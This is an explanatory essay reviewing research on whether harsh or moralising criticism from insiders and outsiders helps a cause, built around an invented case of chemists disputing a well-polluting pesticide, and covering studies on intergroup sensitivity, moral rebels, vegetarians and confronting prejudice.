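# Do Harsh Critics of Their Own Field Help or Hinder Their Cause?

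## What sharp criticism is, and what it means for it to help

Sharp criticism means confrontational, moralising or uncivil criticism. People often aim it at members of their own field or community, such as a psychologist criticising colleagues whose statistics she distrusts, or an eighteenth-century Quaker condemning fellow Quakers who owned slaves. Others who want the same change then disagree about whether the critic is winning people over or driving them away. For example, people who worry about the dangers of AI disagree over whether to condemn the engineers who build it.

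In an invented case, two chemists want manufacturers to withdraw a pesticide that seeps into drinking wells. During questions at the industry's annual meeting, one of them says that the engineers who run the plants are to blame for the illness downstream. The other, who has spent two years talking with those engineers, tells her afterwards that she has alienated them. He says a few had been close to raising the matter with their managers but will now defend the plant because they feel accused themselves. She answers that his two years of talk have not closed a single production line, and that her remark was meant for a reporter in the audience.

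The chemists agree about the pesticide but disagree about who was listening, what those people did next, and whether the accusation was the reason they did it. These are factual questions, at least in principle, but we can't settle them with terms as vague as "harsh" and "help".

### Confrontation, moralising and incivility

Confrontation means opposing someone directly, in person or by name, in a way that calls for an answer. "You told this meeting that the runoff is harmless, so please explain these well samples" is confrontational, though it doesn't insult or blame anyone.

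Moralising means presenting a choice as a matter of right and wrong, and blaming those who choose wrongly. "Making this pesticide is wrong, and those of us who still make it share the blame for the people it has sickened" is a moralising sentence. It could appear in a courteous essay that names no one, and its author includes himself among those to blame.

Incivility ordinarily means rudeness, such as insults, shouting or mockery. Muttering "The people who run that plant are idiots" to a friend over dinner is uncivil, but it confronts nobody, and it criticizes the managers' intelligence, not their morals.

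A critic can do all of this at once, and the angriest ones do. An ally who objects to a critic's "tone" may be objecting to any one of these features, and the remedy depends on which. If the insults repel people, the critic can drop them and keep the charge, but politeness will not help if the blame itself repels people.

Scholars disagree about what counts as incivility. The political scientist Diana Mutz defines it as "communication that violates the norms of politeness for a given culture". The communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi argues that messages are uncivil when they threaten democratic norms, whether or not they are rude. In the first of two experiments in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, Muddiman (2017) asked 258 Americans to rate 24 one-sentence scenes from politics as civil, uncivil or somewhere between. Across the two experiments, participants distinguished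 personal rudeness, such as shouting down a guest, from breaches of fair debate, such as refusing to compromise. They considered both uncivil, but the rudeness worse.

The narrower sense, impoliteness, suits the study of harsh critics better, because a critic can refuse every compromise in courteous language. Muddiman had counted comparing opponents to Nazis as a breach of fair debate when she found such language in news coverage. But when a television host made that comparison in one of her scenes, readers' ratings of the scene correlated with their ratings of swearing and shouting. This suggests that audiences may not separate a grave accusation from plain rudeness, even if a careful speaker would.

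### Who speaks and who listens

The messenger is the person who delivers the criticism to an audience. An insider is a critic whom the target group counts as one of its own, and an outsider is any other critic. The group decides this, whatever the critic's credentials. The chemist at the industry meeting has the right degree, but the plant engineers may see her as an outsider if she works at a university. A harsh enough speech can also turn an insider into an outsider. Identification is how similar a person feels to a group or part of it.

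Audiences respond differently to a critic from their own group, though not always more favourably. In Muddiman's study, readers rated politicians from their own party as more civil than other politicians. In an experiment on Twitter users, described below, a public correction had slightly worse effects when it came from someone of the same party.

At least four audiences may be listening:

- the targets, meaning the people whom the critic is criticising (here the plant engineers);
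- their undecided colleagues, such as a young engineer at another firm who has not thought much about wells;
- the public;
- decision-makers, who include company boards and professional bodies as well as regulators and legislators.

Bystanders, such as the young engineer and the newspaper reader, witness the criticism but are neither its author nor its target.

Critics may have good reason to address people other than their targets. *Protest as a Political Resource* (Lipsky, 1968), a political science study of protest by poor and Black Americans in the 1960s, explains why. Suppose a group wants something from a city agency and has nothing to trade for it. Fifteen people sitting uninvited in the mayor's office have no power over the mayor, but they may get into the newspapers and so reach people whose opinion the mayor does care about. If those people react, the mayor responds to them. On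 this model, protest can work without persuading its target.

The route has drawbacks. Lipsky argued that a protest leader must satisfy officials, the wider public, the press and the leader's own followers, and that these four groups want different things. Angry speech can hold together followers who expect no material gain soon, and it attracts reporters. But it can also alienate possible allies and shut the leader out of bargaining with officials. What reporters choose to cover matters particularly for people who criticise their own side. Lipsky quotes a complaint that Floyd McKissick, then head of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organisation, made to newspaper editors in 1967. McKissick said that the white press would report only two kinds of statement from a Black man: an attack on another Black man, or something that sounded radical or violent.

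One solution, according to Lipsky, is for a movement to divide its leadership so that different speakers can address different audiences. Many movements divide this way without planning to. A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest, and a critic in it may affect how people see the moderates as well as how they see her.

### What counts as helping

Criticism can help a cause by producing at least five different outcomes.

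| Outcome | In the pesticide case | Where a researcher would look |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The reporter writes about the outburst | News archives, records of online searches |
| Belief | Readers conclude that the wells are unsafe | Survey questions about the wells |
| Support for the cause | Readers want the pesticide withdrawn | Survey questions about a ban, donations, membership |
| Changed conduct | An engineer refuses to work on the product | Employment and production records |
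| Changed rules | A regulator bans the pesticide, or the company drops it | Statutes, company policies |

Progress on one line of the table does not guarantee progress on the next. A reader may accept that the wells are unsafe and still want nothing to do with the people campaigning about them. An engineer may leave the plant because his neighbours have stopped speaking to him, without changing his mind about the pesticide.

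According to the Brookings podcast *How does activism affect the climate debate?* (2024), climate activists define an action's success by the media attention it gets, and disruptive stunts get attention although the general public has never liked them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff named this problem in *The activist's dilemma* (2020): protests that raise awareness or put pressure on institutions are also likely to reduce popular support for the movement.

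Researchers know more about effects on public opinion than about effects on policy. In *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage towards climate action. They found moderate evidence of effects on voting and on politicians' public statements, and only suggestive evidence of effects on policy and emissions.

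The same act can also help with one audience and hurt with another. Correcting a falsehood in public is a mild form of confrontation, and researchers have studied both the people who watch it and the person corrected.

Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, tested how corrections affect onlookers. They showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed in which a user claimed that pasteurising milk kills its nutrients. In some versions, two other users replied with the facts and links to US health agencies. The replies were neutral, sympathetic or insulting; one of the insulting ones told the poster not to be "stupid". Participants who saw any of these corrections held fewer false beliefs about milk afterwards than those who saw the claim go unanswered, and the tone of the replies made no detectable difference to those beliefs. When the replies were insulting, however, participants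 also judged the original post to be less civil, even though it was the same in every version.

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) studied how people react to being corrected. They used automated accounts that passed for human to reply to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. The replies were polite, along the lines of "I'm uncertain about this article", and linked to a fact-checking site. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, over the next 24 hours the news sources these users retweeted were about 1% less accurate, and the language of their retweets was about 3% more toxic. The posts they wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that embarrassment drew their attention away from accuracy.

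So a public correction seems to inform onlookers but make the person corrected behave slightly worse, even when the correction is courteous. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two experiments dealt with different subjects, milk and party politics, and neither measured both groups. But the contrast does match what the two chemists were arguing about.

### How to read the evidence

Vignette experiments isolate the effect of tone better than any other method. Researchers write two versions of a short account that differ in one thing, then randomly assign each reader to one version. Half the readers might see the chemist call the engineers culpable, while the other half see her ask them to look at the samples. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the groups' answers larger than chance would produce comes from the wording.

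These experiments give up realism, because the readers usually have no job at stake, meet the critic once, and answer within minutes. Bode and colleagues' simulated feed has the same limits. The minimum viewing time was only 15 seconds, and even the insulting replies scored near the middle of a seven-point scale of incivility. The researchers warn that rudeness may matter more on emotional or partisan subjects than on raw milk.

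The finding of "no difference" also depends on the study's statistical power, which is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the 610 participants split evenly, about 150 people saw each version. Comparing two groups of that size gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, and would often miss smaller differences. The result is therefore good evidence against a large penalty for insults in that setting, but weak evidence against a small one.

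Some experimenters also ask how an effect comes about. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through an intermediate step. *The activist's dilemma* proposes that observers judge an extreme protest immoral, feel less emotional connection to the movement, identify with it less, and so support it less. The researchers controlled which protest people saw but could only measure the feelings that followed, so the order of these steps rests partly on assumption.

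Surveys taken before and after a real event avoid this artificiality. Commons Library's *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, an Australian campaigners' summary of the 50-study review, includes a study that surveyed the same panel of Germans repeatedly and found that concern about climate change rose by about 1.2 percentage points after protests. But a heatwave or an election in the same weeks could also raise concern, and to rule that out researchers need to compare the panel with similar people whom the protest did not reach. Even then, they are measuring the combined effect of the crowds, press coverage, message and tone, and cannot tell how much the tone contributed.

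A single historical success is even harder to interpret. In 2021 the campaign group Insulate Britain blocked British motorways to demand better-insulated homes. Mentions of home insulation rose in the press and in Parliament, and the government later adopted an insulation scheme. But gas prices soared over the same period, which gave ministers another reason to act. Researchers summarised by the Commons Library suggest a 10% chance that the group brought the policy forward by about a year, an expected gain of about five weeks.

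The effect of a harsh critic's tone is harder to isolate, because it is mixed with the effects of their evidence, timing and allies, and of what more courteous people were doing at the same time. Nobody can rerun the events with a gentler critic. People also tend to remember harsh critics whose causes succeeded and forget those whose causes failed, so a list of famous examples will make harshness look more effective than it is.

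Historical documents can still rule out some explanations. If the pesticide maker's minutes record that the company decided, a week before the annual meeting, to withdraw the product, then the chemist's speech at the meeting did not cause the withdrawal, even if either chemist remembers it differently.

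## Experiments on criticism from insiders and outsiders

Psychologists have run many vignette experiments in which the same criticism comes from different speakers. These experiments can show whose criticism an audience will tolerate, but most don't vary the tone, so they can't show whether a harsh remark works better than a mild one.

The main finding is the intergroup sensitivity effect: people take the same criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from an insider.

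### The same words from two speakers

*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) gave the effect its name. In the first experiment, Australians read scripts in which a speaker either criticized or praised Australia. Some readers learned that the speaker was Australian, others that the speaker came from another country. Readers tolerated the Australian's criticisms surprisingly well but reacted defensively to the foreigner's. The same pattern appeared when university students read criticism of university students. A further experiment traced the difference to readers' belief that an insider's criticisms were more legitimate and more constructive.

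Hornsey and Imani's *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (2004) reports three more experiments with Australian readers. Participants read an interview in which the speaker called Australians intolerant of Asians, racist towards Aborigines and uncultured. According to *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), a University of Queensland press release about this work, most readers agreed when the speaker was Australian and only 5% strongly disagreed, but when the speaker was English, few agreed and half strongly disagreed. Readers also found the English critic less likeable.

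Calling one's compatriots racist is a moral accusation, so these results bear on harsh criticism as well as mild. An insider could make that accusation, at least in writing, and still have most readers agree. But it was easy to accept, because each reader could assume that the speaker meant other Australians. An engineer who hears that the people running her plant are to blame for illness downstream can less easily assume that the speaker means someone else.

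### Why experience does not help a foreigner

Hornsey and Imani tested whether insiders' criticism is better received because insiders know more about their group. They varied how much a foreign critic knew about Australia, and found that a foreigner who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as one who had never visited.

The researchers also asked readers how experienced the critic seemed and whether the critic meant to be constructive. Readers' judgments of the critic's intentions statistically explained the gap between Australian and foreign critics, but their judgments of the critic's experience did not. In the third experiment, experience again did not help outsiders, but inexperience could hurt insiders.

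In Hornsey's interpretation, people judge criticism partly by the critic's perceived motives, assuming that an insider wants the group to do better and an outsider wants to harm it. This fits the evidence, but, as with other mediation analyses, the order of the steps is partly assumed. Some readers may have disliked the speaker first and inferred bad motives afterwards.

### A rule about who may criticise whom

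Defensiveness about one's own group might not fully explain why people object more to criticism from outsiders. Many people also follow a convention that you may complain about your own family but not about someone else's. People outside the criticised group should mind who does the criticising if readers are enforcing this general rule, but not if they are protecting their own group.

Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, gave British participants criticisms of Australians. Although their own national pride was not at stake, participants responded better to both the comments and the speaker when the critic was Australian. As in the Australian experiments, the speaker's perceived motives explained the difference, but experience did not. In a separate study, the researchers found direct evidence that people regard criticism from within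 a group as more acceptable by convention.

In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) tested both explanations in a larger experiment. They criticised the classic studies as largely underpowered and reliant on self-reports, in which participants had nothing at stake. Underpowered studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the size of an effect, so the early results may overstate the insider's advantage. Thürmer and McCrea preregistered their experiment, fixing the plan before they collected data. They varied whether the critic belonged to the criticised group and whether the participant did.

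The effect appeared among members of the criticised group and was even larger among bystanders, both in what people said and in what they did. The researchers had wrongly predicted that bystanders would object only in words and that only the most committed members of a criticised group would give something up to respond. Participants were also more sensitive to criticism of the other group than to criticism of their own, which is hard to explain as self-defence.

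The result matters for critics who say they are addressing the public rather than the people they criticise. If onlookers apply a rule about who may criticise whom, an outsider starts at a disadvantage with the public too.

Thürmer and McCrea also studied how members of a criticised group respond to an outsider's remarks, describing ten experiments in a conference summary, *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (2022). In five, with 656 participants in all, people put off their own tasks to argue with criticism more when it came from an outsider than when the same criticism came from an insider. In the other five, with 787 participants, they paid more to punish the outsider. Two larger studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed the effect.

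Most of this later evidence comes from one circle of researchers. An online atlas of replications lists the 2021 experiment as a successful replication of *Beyond motivated reasoning*, Thürmer and McCrea's own earlier work on hostile reactions to outsiders. As of August 2026, the atlas listed no attempts to replicate their bystander test. In *Intergroup Sensitivity Across Cultures*, a preregistration for a cross-cultural test, Thürmer, Reichert and colleagues (2022) noted that no one had yet compared cultures systematically.

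The University of Salzburg's *ISEai FWF Project* page lists the newest extensions, which come from the same circle. A 2025 study linked criticism from another group to aggression among supporters of Austria's football team during the 2024 European championship. In a 2026 study on climate change, Americans and Europeans rejected a Chinese participant's criticism that the West was doing too little, but accepted the same comments from either an American or a European. An exploratory analysis found this gap only among people who believed at least moderately in climate change, so agreeing about the problem did not make them more open to an outsider.

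### When insiders lose their advantage

How people respond to an insider's criticism depends partly on the audience. *Keeping it to Ourselves* (Elder, Sutton and Douglas, 2005) reports two experiments. In the first, people responded better to insiders than to outsiders, as usual, when the critic spoke privately, but not when the critic was clearly addressing a large public audience. In the second, every critic was an insider, and readers judged both the criticism and the critics more harshly when the critics spoke to outsiders than when they spoke to their own group. The pesticide chemist was in the same position as the critics who spoke to outsiders, since she made her remark at an industry meeting but meant it for a reporter.

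*A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016), a master's thesis, describes an experiment that Hornsey and colleagues published in 2007. Students reacted more negatively to an insider's criticism when they thought fellow students would see their answers than when they answered in private. Colleagues who denounce a critic in a meeting may therefore be less hostile than they look.

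Open conflict also removes the insider's advantage. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010), in *United we stand*, asked Muslim Indonesians to read an interview criticising Muslims, attributed to either a Muslim or a Christian. Beforehand, half the participants read an article about intense conflict between the two religions in Indonesia, and the other half read a neutral one. Those who read about conflict were more negative about the Muslim critic and his comments than those who read the neutral article, so the Muslim critic did no better than the Christian one.

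However, the article on conflict did not change how much readers agreed with the criticism or what motives they attributed to the critic. This is mildly encouraging for advocates, since an insider who speaks up during a conflict may become less popular without becoming less persuasive. It also suggests that presumed motives don't explain everything, because readers liked the Muslim critic less without thinking any worse of his intentions.

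According to Tan's review, insiders also lose their advantage if they have just joined the group or if readers think they identify only weakly with it.

### Moral failings and poor work

Most of these experiments concern criticism of a whole group, such as a nation. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, studied criticism of individuals at work. They asked people in a range of jobs to recall occasions when a colleague other than their boss had criticised them. The criticism concerned either competence, such as working too slowly, or morality, such as cheating or leaving the work to others. Insiders were usually from the same team, and outsiders from another team or department.

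In the first study, 196 people each recalled one criticism from an insider and one from an outsider. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had accepted each criticism and changed their behaviour. Criticism from insiders scored higher, at 3.93 against 3.24. Criticism of competence scored slightly higher than moral criticism, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

In the second study, 385 people each recalled both kinds of criticism, which made the comparison more sensitive. Criticism of competence now scored 3.42 and moral criticism 2.86. After moral criticism, people thought worse of the critic and felt less motivated to improve. The insiders' advantage shrank, with insiders scoring 3.28 and outsiders 3.00, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers found no sign in either study that moral criticism was less damaging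 for insiders than for outsiders.

However, moral criticism caused slightly more guilt and shame, and people who felt more of these emotions reported changing more. This effect was too small to offset moral criticism's other disadvantages.

The two kinds of criticism referred to different incidents, and people may find it easier to speed up than to admit dishonesty. Participants also reported their changes in behaviour from memory. Still, this is some evidence that moralising has a drawback beyond the dislike that people can attract just by acting on moral grounds, without criticising anyone. Rösler and colleagues suggest that when a fault has both a moral and a practical side, the critic should address the practical one. A colleague of an engineer who faked a well sample can follow this advice by complaining about the missing data, but it is little use to a chemist who thinks that competent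 people are making a product nobody should make.

### After a company merger

In *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) came closest to a workplace test that held the critic's words constant. They asked 452 people, recruited online, to imagine having worked for five years at a large retailer that had just bought a small company. During a coffee break, a colleague called Alex complains that the workplace has a bad feel and its leadership could be better. Half the participants read that Alex had always worked for the retailer, and the other half read that Alex came from the company it had bought.

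Participants reacted more negatively to the newcomer's complaints than to the established colleague's, at 3.49 against 2.71 on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of study. Participants also thought the newcomer was less entitled to complain and less attached to the company. Yet they accepted both as colleagues, rating how far Alex belonged to their organisation at 4.15 out of 5 for the newcomer and 4.50 for the established colleague.

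A second experiment, with 587 people, tested whether the chief executive could make readers more open to Alex's complaints by saying that the firm had bought the other company to learn from it. The researchers found no evidence that this worked. The insider's advantage reappeared, but it was 0.28 standard deviations, less than half as large as in the first experiment. Liang and colleagues also disclosed an earlier experiment that they left out because many participants had misunderstood the scenario and the results were inconclusive. The effect probably exists inside companies, but its size there is uncertain.

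### What helps an outsider

Outsiders often have something worth hearing, and Liang and colleagues review several ways researchers have tried to narrow the gap. Outsiders' criticism is better received when they describe behaviour concretely, for instance by saying that Italians "talk loudly" rather than "are noisy". It also helps if they praise something else about the group or admit to a similar problem in their own. Saying that the criticism applies only to some members doesn't help, and neither do strong arguments.

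Outsiders can also speak as members of a larger group that includes their listeners. Tan reports that an outsider who says "we" meets less resistance than one who says "they". Pronouns may therefore explain some of the gap between reactions to insiders and outsiders in the standard experiments. In Liang and colleagues' script, as in the original 2002 study, the insider spoke of "our" group and the outsider of "your" group.

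In *They Have a Point*, Ireland, Turner and colleagues tested two of these remedies on a harder subject, race in the United States. Their 827 participants, mostly undergraduates, were European American, African American or Latino American. Each read an interview in which a speaker criticised the participant's racial group. The speaker belonged either to that group or to another. Speakers from another group either gave the criticism plainly, praised the group first, or criticised their own group as well.

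It made no reliable difference when speakers also criticised their own group, although this had worked in earlier research on nationality. The researchers suggest that readers who already suspected prejudice were not reassured to hear that the speaker's group had faults too. The critic in the earlier research had also accused both countries of neglecting racism. Here the speaker's group had different faults from the reader's, so the admission may have sounded less like a shared problem.

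Opening with praise worked better. On a seven-point scale of how favourably people viewed the comments, Latino Americans gave 2.44 to an outsider who offered no praise, 3.61 to an outsider who began with praise, and 3.83 to an insider. The paper's abstract says that praise did not help with African Americans, but its detailed results show their ratings of outsiders rising from 2.40 without praise to 3.24 with it, compared with 3.88 for an insider. Praise does seem to have helped, though it left outsiders further behind insiders than in the other two groups.

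Neither who the critic was nor how the criticism was put changed how willing participants said they were to take corrective action, such as volunteering with a relevant organisation. Ireland and colleagues review earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, outsiders did more than insiders to strengthen people's intention to act for the environment. In another, meat eaters became more interested in sustainable habits after hearing from a fellow meat eater than from a vegan. Critics who want to change behaviour therefore can't assume that the best-liked messenger will do so.

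### One warning from three people

Suppose engineers at a pesticide plant hear this warning: "The well samples show our product getting into drinking water, and production should stop until we know why." The speaker could be a current engineer at the plant, one who resigned, or a hydrologist who has never worked in the industry and says "your product."

The studies predict that the serving engineer will get the best hearing of the three if she speaks at a staff meeting. Her colleagues will tend to assume that she wants the plant to do better, unless she is new or seems not to care about it. If she gives the same warning to a newspaper, or while campaigners are blocking the gates, they will probably show her less goodwill, though the Indonesian experiment suggests that they may agree with her just as much. The experiments don't cover cases where the listeners' wages depend on the product or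 a manager can punish anyone who sides with her.

None of these experiments tested a critic who had left the group, so they offer no direct evidence about the former engineer. How the group receives him probably depends on whether its members still count him as one of them. If they see his resignation as a rejection, he becomes an outsider, and Hornsey and Imani's results suggest that his years at the plant will then do little to win them over. But they might instead see that he gave up a salary over the wells and take that as proof of good faith. The lack of evidence matters because people do resign with public warnings, as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic did in September 2026.

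The hydrologist can expect the coolest reception from the engineers, however good her data are. Neighbours reading about the dispute may also think it isn't her place to criticise. She could improve her reception by describing particular samples, crediting the plant for something it does well, and speaking as someone who drinks the same water. *Keeping it to Ourselves* suggests that the engineers might judge her and the serving engineer much alike if both took the warning to a large public audience. Readers' ratings of a critic don't show whether any engineer would then take the samples to a manager.

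## Experiments on moral reproach

Allies who want a harsh critic to tone it down often argue that reproach fails because it alienates people. This assumes that people dislike those who reproach them, that they won't change for someone they dislike, and that the critic's targets are the audience that matters. Psychologists have mostly studied dislike of critics and changes in conduct in separate experiments. They have found that reproach makes people like critics less, but that people sometimes change their conduct in response to a critic they resent.

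### Disliking someone who refuses

People can feel reproached even when nobody has criticized them. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on how people react to someone who refuses, on principle, to do what they have just done themselves.

In three of the experiments, participants played a detective who had to pick the most likely burglar from three suspects. According to Reinhart's *Resenting moral rebels* (2017), the researchers wrote the descriptions so that the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. Participants then read a form that another participant had supposedly filled in. This person had either accused the Black suspect or refused to choose because it was "offensive to make a black man the obvious suspect".

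Participants who had accused the Black suspect liked someone who had refused to do so less than someone who had made the same accusation. In the largest of these experiments, with 117 men, the gap was 0.61 standard deviations, according to *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a review of the paper on the statistical blog Replication Index. Participants who rated the same people without having done the task showed no such dislike.

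The remaining experiment, with 60 people, replaced the detective task with a speech against one's own beliefs. People who had made the speech preferred someone who had also made it, while uninvolved observers preferred someone who had refused.

The refuser never addressed the participants and did not know what they had chosen. He condemned the task in a note, and they had to infer that his condemnation applied to them too.

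### Why a refusal can feel like an accusation

Monin and colleagues attribute the dislike to people's desire to see themselves as moral. In their account, someone who refuses a task on principle implies that it was wrong for everyone, because moral rules, unlike tastes in food, apply to everyone. Participants who did the task therefore expect the person who refused to look down on them. They respond by thinking less of that person, which makes the person's low opinion of them easier to dismiss.

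The researchers tested parts of this account. In the experiment with 117 men, participants' belief that the refuser would dislike them statistically explained their dislike of him. As in other mediation analyses, however, the dislike may have come first.

The last experiment also changed how secure people felt. Before reading the other person's form, some participants spent eight minutes writing about a recent occasion when they had shown a quality they valued in themselves, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. The others listed what they had eaten over the past two days. Only those who had listed their meals disliked the refuser. If the result is sound, a threatened self-image causes the dislike, and people who feel sure of their own decency can hear a moral objection more calmly. That might also be why opening with praise helped outsiders in Ireland and colleagues' experiment.

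The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated about 100 published psychology experiments, reran the self-affirmation experiment online with 75 people and found no reliable difference between the conditions. Participants who had not affirmed themselves rated the refuser lower than the obedient person (0.27 against 0.98), but a gap that size could be due to chance. Monin objected that the replication had replaced the eight-minute essay with a short online question.

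Replication Index points out that the replicators planned their sample around the largest effect in the original paper, so they had too few people to detect a smaller one. It adds that the original results clustered improbably close to the threshold for significance, which can happen when researchers report selectively. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second attempt, from a collection of student projects, and records both attempts as failures. People who have gone along with something probably resent those who refuse, but less than Monin and colleagues first reported, and the benefit of self-affirmation is more doubtful.

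### What meat eaters expect vegetarians to think

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) looked for the same reaction in meat eaters' views of vegetarians, rather than in response to a task invented for the laboratory. Do-gooder derogation means disparaging people who act on moral grounds because you expect them to judge you. Most meat eaters have eaten meat since childhood without much guilt, so if they disparage vegetarians, the reason can't be a bad conscience over something the experimenter has just made them do.

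In the first study, 47 meat-eating students rated people's morality on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated themselves 1.60 on average, but expected vegetarians who saw what they ate to rate them −0.47. They rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than meat eaters, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points.

The researchers also asked the students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" or "annoying". Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior tended to give more negative words (r = −0.52).

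To test whether expected judgement causes the disparagement, Minson and Monin varied the order of the questions they gave 255 other students. Half considered how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the other half did so afterwards. Those who considered it first disparaged vegetarians more, scoring 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale. The effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers had told neither group anything about vegetarians.

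The students who had rated vegetarians worse then defended meat-eating slightly less than the others, scoring 4.92 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale. Minson and Monin suggest that criticising vegetarians relieved the threat of being judged, so these students had less need to defend their diet. Another 37 students, who had not thought about vegetarians' judgement, scored 4.85, which fits that explanation. But the researchers had not predicted the result, it was not statistically significant in the simplest analysis, and they call their interpretation speculative. Within each group, the students who thought worst of vegetarians were also the keenest on meat.

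Meat eaters also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians rated it at −0.33. Some of the resentment toward a moral minority is therefore a response to contempt that its members don't feel. A critic who openly blames people confirms their suspicion. Minson and Monin did not test whether open blame makes the resentment worse, because no vegetarian in their studies criticised anyone.

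### Stereotypes of activists

Disparaging a critic matters more to the cause if it puts people off acting. The psychologist Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) tested this in five studies of feminists and environmentalists. According to Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, which excerpts their abstract, negative stereotypes of activists made participants less willing to associate with them or adopt the behaviour they promoted.

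The most telling comparison varied who gave the advice. Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* quotes the researchers' finding that participants were less motivated to act in environmentally friendly ways when the advocate was a "typical" environmentalist than when the advocate was an "atypical" one or was not described as either.

This is the best support here for the view that disliked advocates fail. However, the researchers measured what participants felt motivated to do soon after reading about an activist, and did not track whether they later recycled. Bashir also cautions, in a University of Toronto article, that the work concerns how people perceive activists, who may not be militant or eccentric. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel add that stereotypes of activists vary and that some are positive.

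Bashir's participants also reacted to activists as a type, without having been accused of anything in particular. People might respond differently when a critic points to something they have just done.

### Confronting people about a biased answer

Czopp, Monteith and Mark (2006) studied that situation. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on confrontation, describes the 2006 study's method. Participants saw photographs of people with short descriptions and had to infer something about each person. Some descriptions had both a stereotypical and an innocent reading. For example, "This person can be found behind bars", beneath a photograph of a Black man, could describe a criminal or a bartender.

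Most participants gave some stereotypical answers. They exchanged typed messages with a partner, who pointed out that they had said "some stereotypical things like criminal, bum, and welfare" about Black people. Participants then did the task again with new items, and the researchers counted their stereotypical answers.

People who had faced this criticism gave fewer such answers the second time. They felt angry or uncomfortable and thought less of the person who had confronted them, but they were also disappointed in themselves. In a further experiment, participants who had been confronted later expressed less prejudice on a questionnaire.

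The researchers also varied how hostile the confrontation was. Hostile messages made participants feel worse and like the confronter less than calm messages did. Yet both kinds reduced stereotypical answers, with no clear difference between them. Whether the confronter was Black or White didn't affect the later answers either.

People did not ignore the critics they disliked, or the hostile confronters would have had less effect. Monteith, one of the researchers, writes in a later guest post for an advocacy research group that the social penalties for confronting people "do not interfere in the least with bias reduction". She says people who might speak up must choose between being liked and having a chance of changing someone's behaviour. Her wording is stronger than the data allow, but the experiments do show that a critic's popularity is a poor guide to how much she changes people's behaviour.

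### How far the finding extends

Wood and colleagues combined 91 results from 36 separate samples of participants. On average, people who were confronted showed less bias afterwards than people who were not, by 0.54 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The results varied so much that the researchers estimated a new study could plausibly find anything from a modest increase in bias to a very large reduction.

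Confrontation had its largest effect on the use of stereotypes. It had a smaller effect on people's intentions to watch their own behaviour, and it did not significantly reduce the prejudiced beliefs they reported on questionnaires. Confrontation may therefore teach people to stop saying something without persuading them that it is false, which is still an improvement for the people the remarks were aimed at.

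Wood and colleagues also compared styles of confrontation. Almost every confrontation included some information, such as a statement that an answer was stereotypical. Some were also aggressive, warning people that others would not like them or hire them. Aggression made no significant difference to how much bias fell, nor did it matter whether the confronter belonged to the participant's own group. The studies in the previous section did find a preference for insiders, but they mostly measured how people received criticism rather than what they did next. However, few studies tried each style, so the comparison would have missed moderate differences.

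There are other reasons for caution. The typical participant was a White American student aged about 19. Most researchers measured bias within minutes of confronting participants, often with the same kind of task that had prompted the confrontation. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. This can be a sign that failed experiments went unpublished, although Wood and colleagues doubt that unpublished experiments explain the whole pattern.

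The only evidence from outside laboratories and online surveys came from Munger (2016), an experiment that used automated Twitter accounts to reprimand people for posting racial slurs. Accounts that appeared to belong to white people reduced the slurs for some weeks, but the effect had faded after two months. Wood and colleagues could not distinguish the average effect across Munger's results from zero.

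Wood and colleagues review one theory of why confrontation might work even when people resent it. Confrontation makes people notice that they have fallen short of their own standards or those of the people around them. They feel guilty, think about what they did, and catch themselves next time. On this theory, confrontation works only if people accept that the criticism is valid.

Most American students already believe it is wrong to stereotype Black people, so the critic only has to show them that they have done it. Kroeper notes in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire* that researchers have tested confrontation only in settings where norms of equality are strong. In those settings, confrontation worked even on highly prejudiced people who reject egalitarian values, perhaps because they knew others would disapprove.

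A plant engineer who hears that his pesticide is poisoning people is in a different position. He may believe that it is safe, or that his job is to run the plant and the regulator's is to judge the product. His colleagues may well agree with him, so the accusation doesn't show that he has fallen short of any standard he or they accept. He would also have to give up much more than the word "criminal" in a guessing game. In workplace research by Rösler and colleagues, moral criticism also lowered people's motivation to improve.

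These differences suggest that reproach is most likely to change conduct when people already accept the standard, can see that they broke it, and can comply without giving up much. This is a conjecture from comparing studies, since no experiment here varied all three conditions. If it is right, a critic might shame an engineer into releasing well samples that company rules already require him to release, but fail completely to shame him into resigning.

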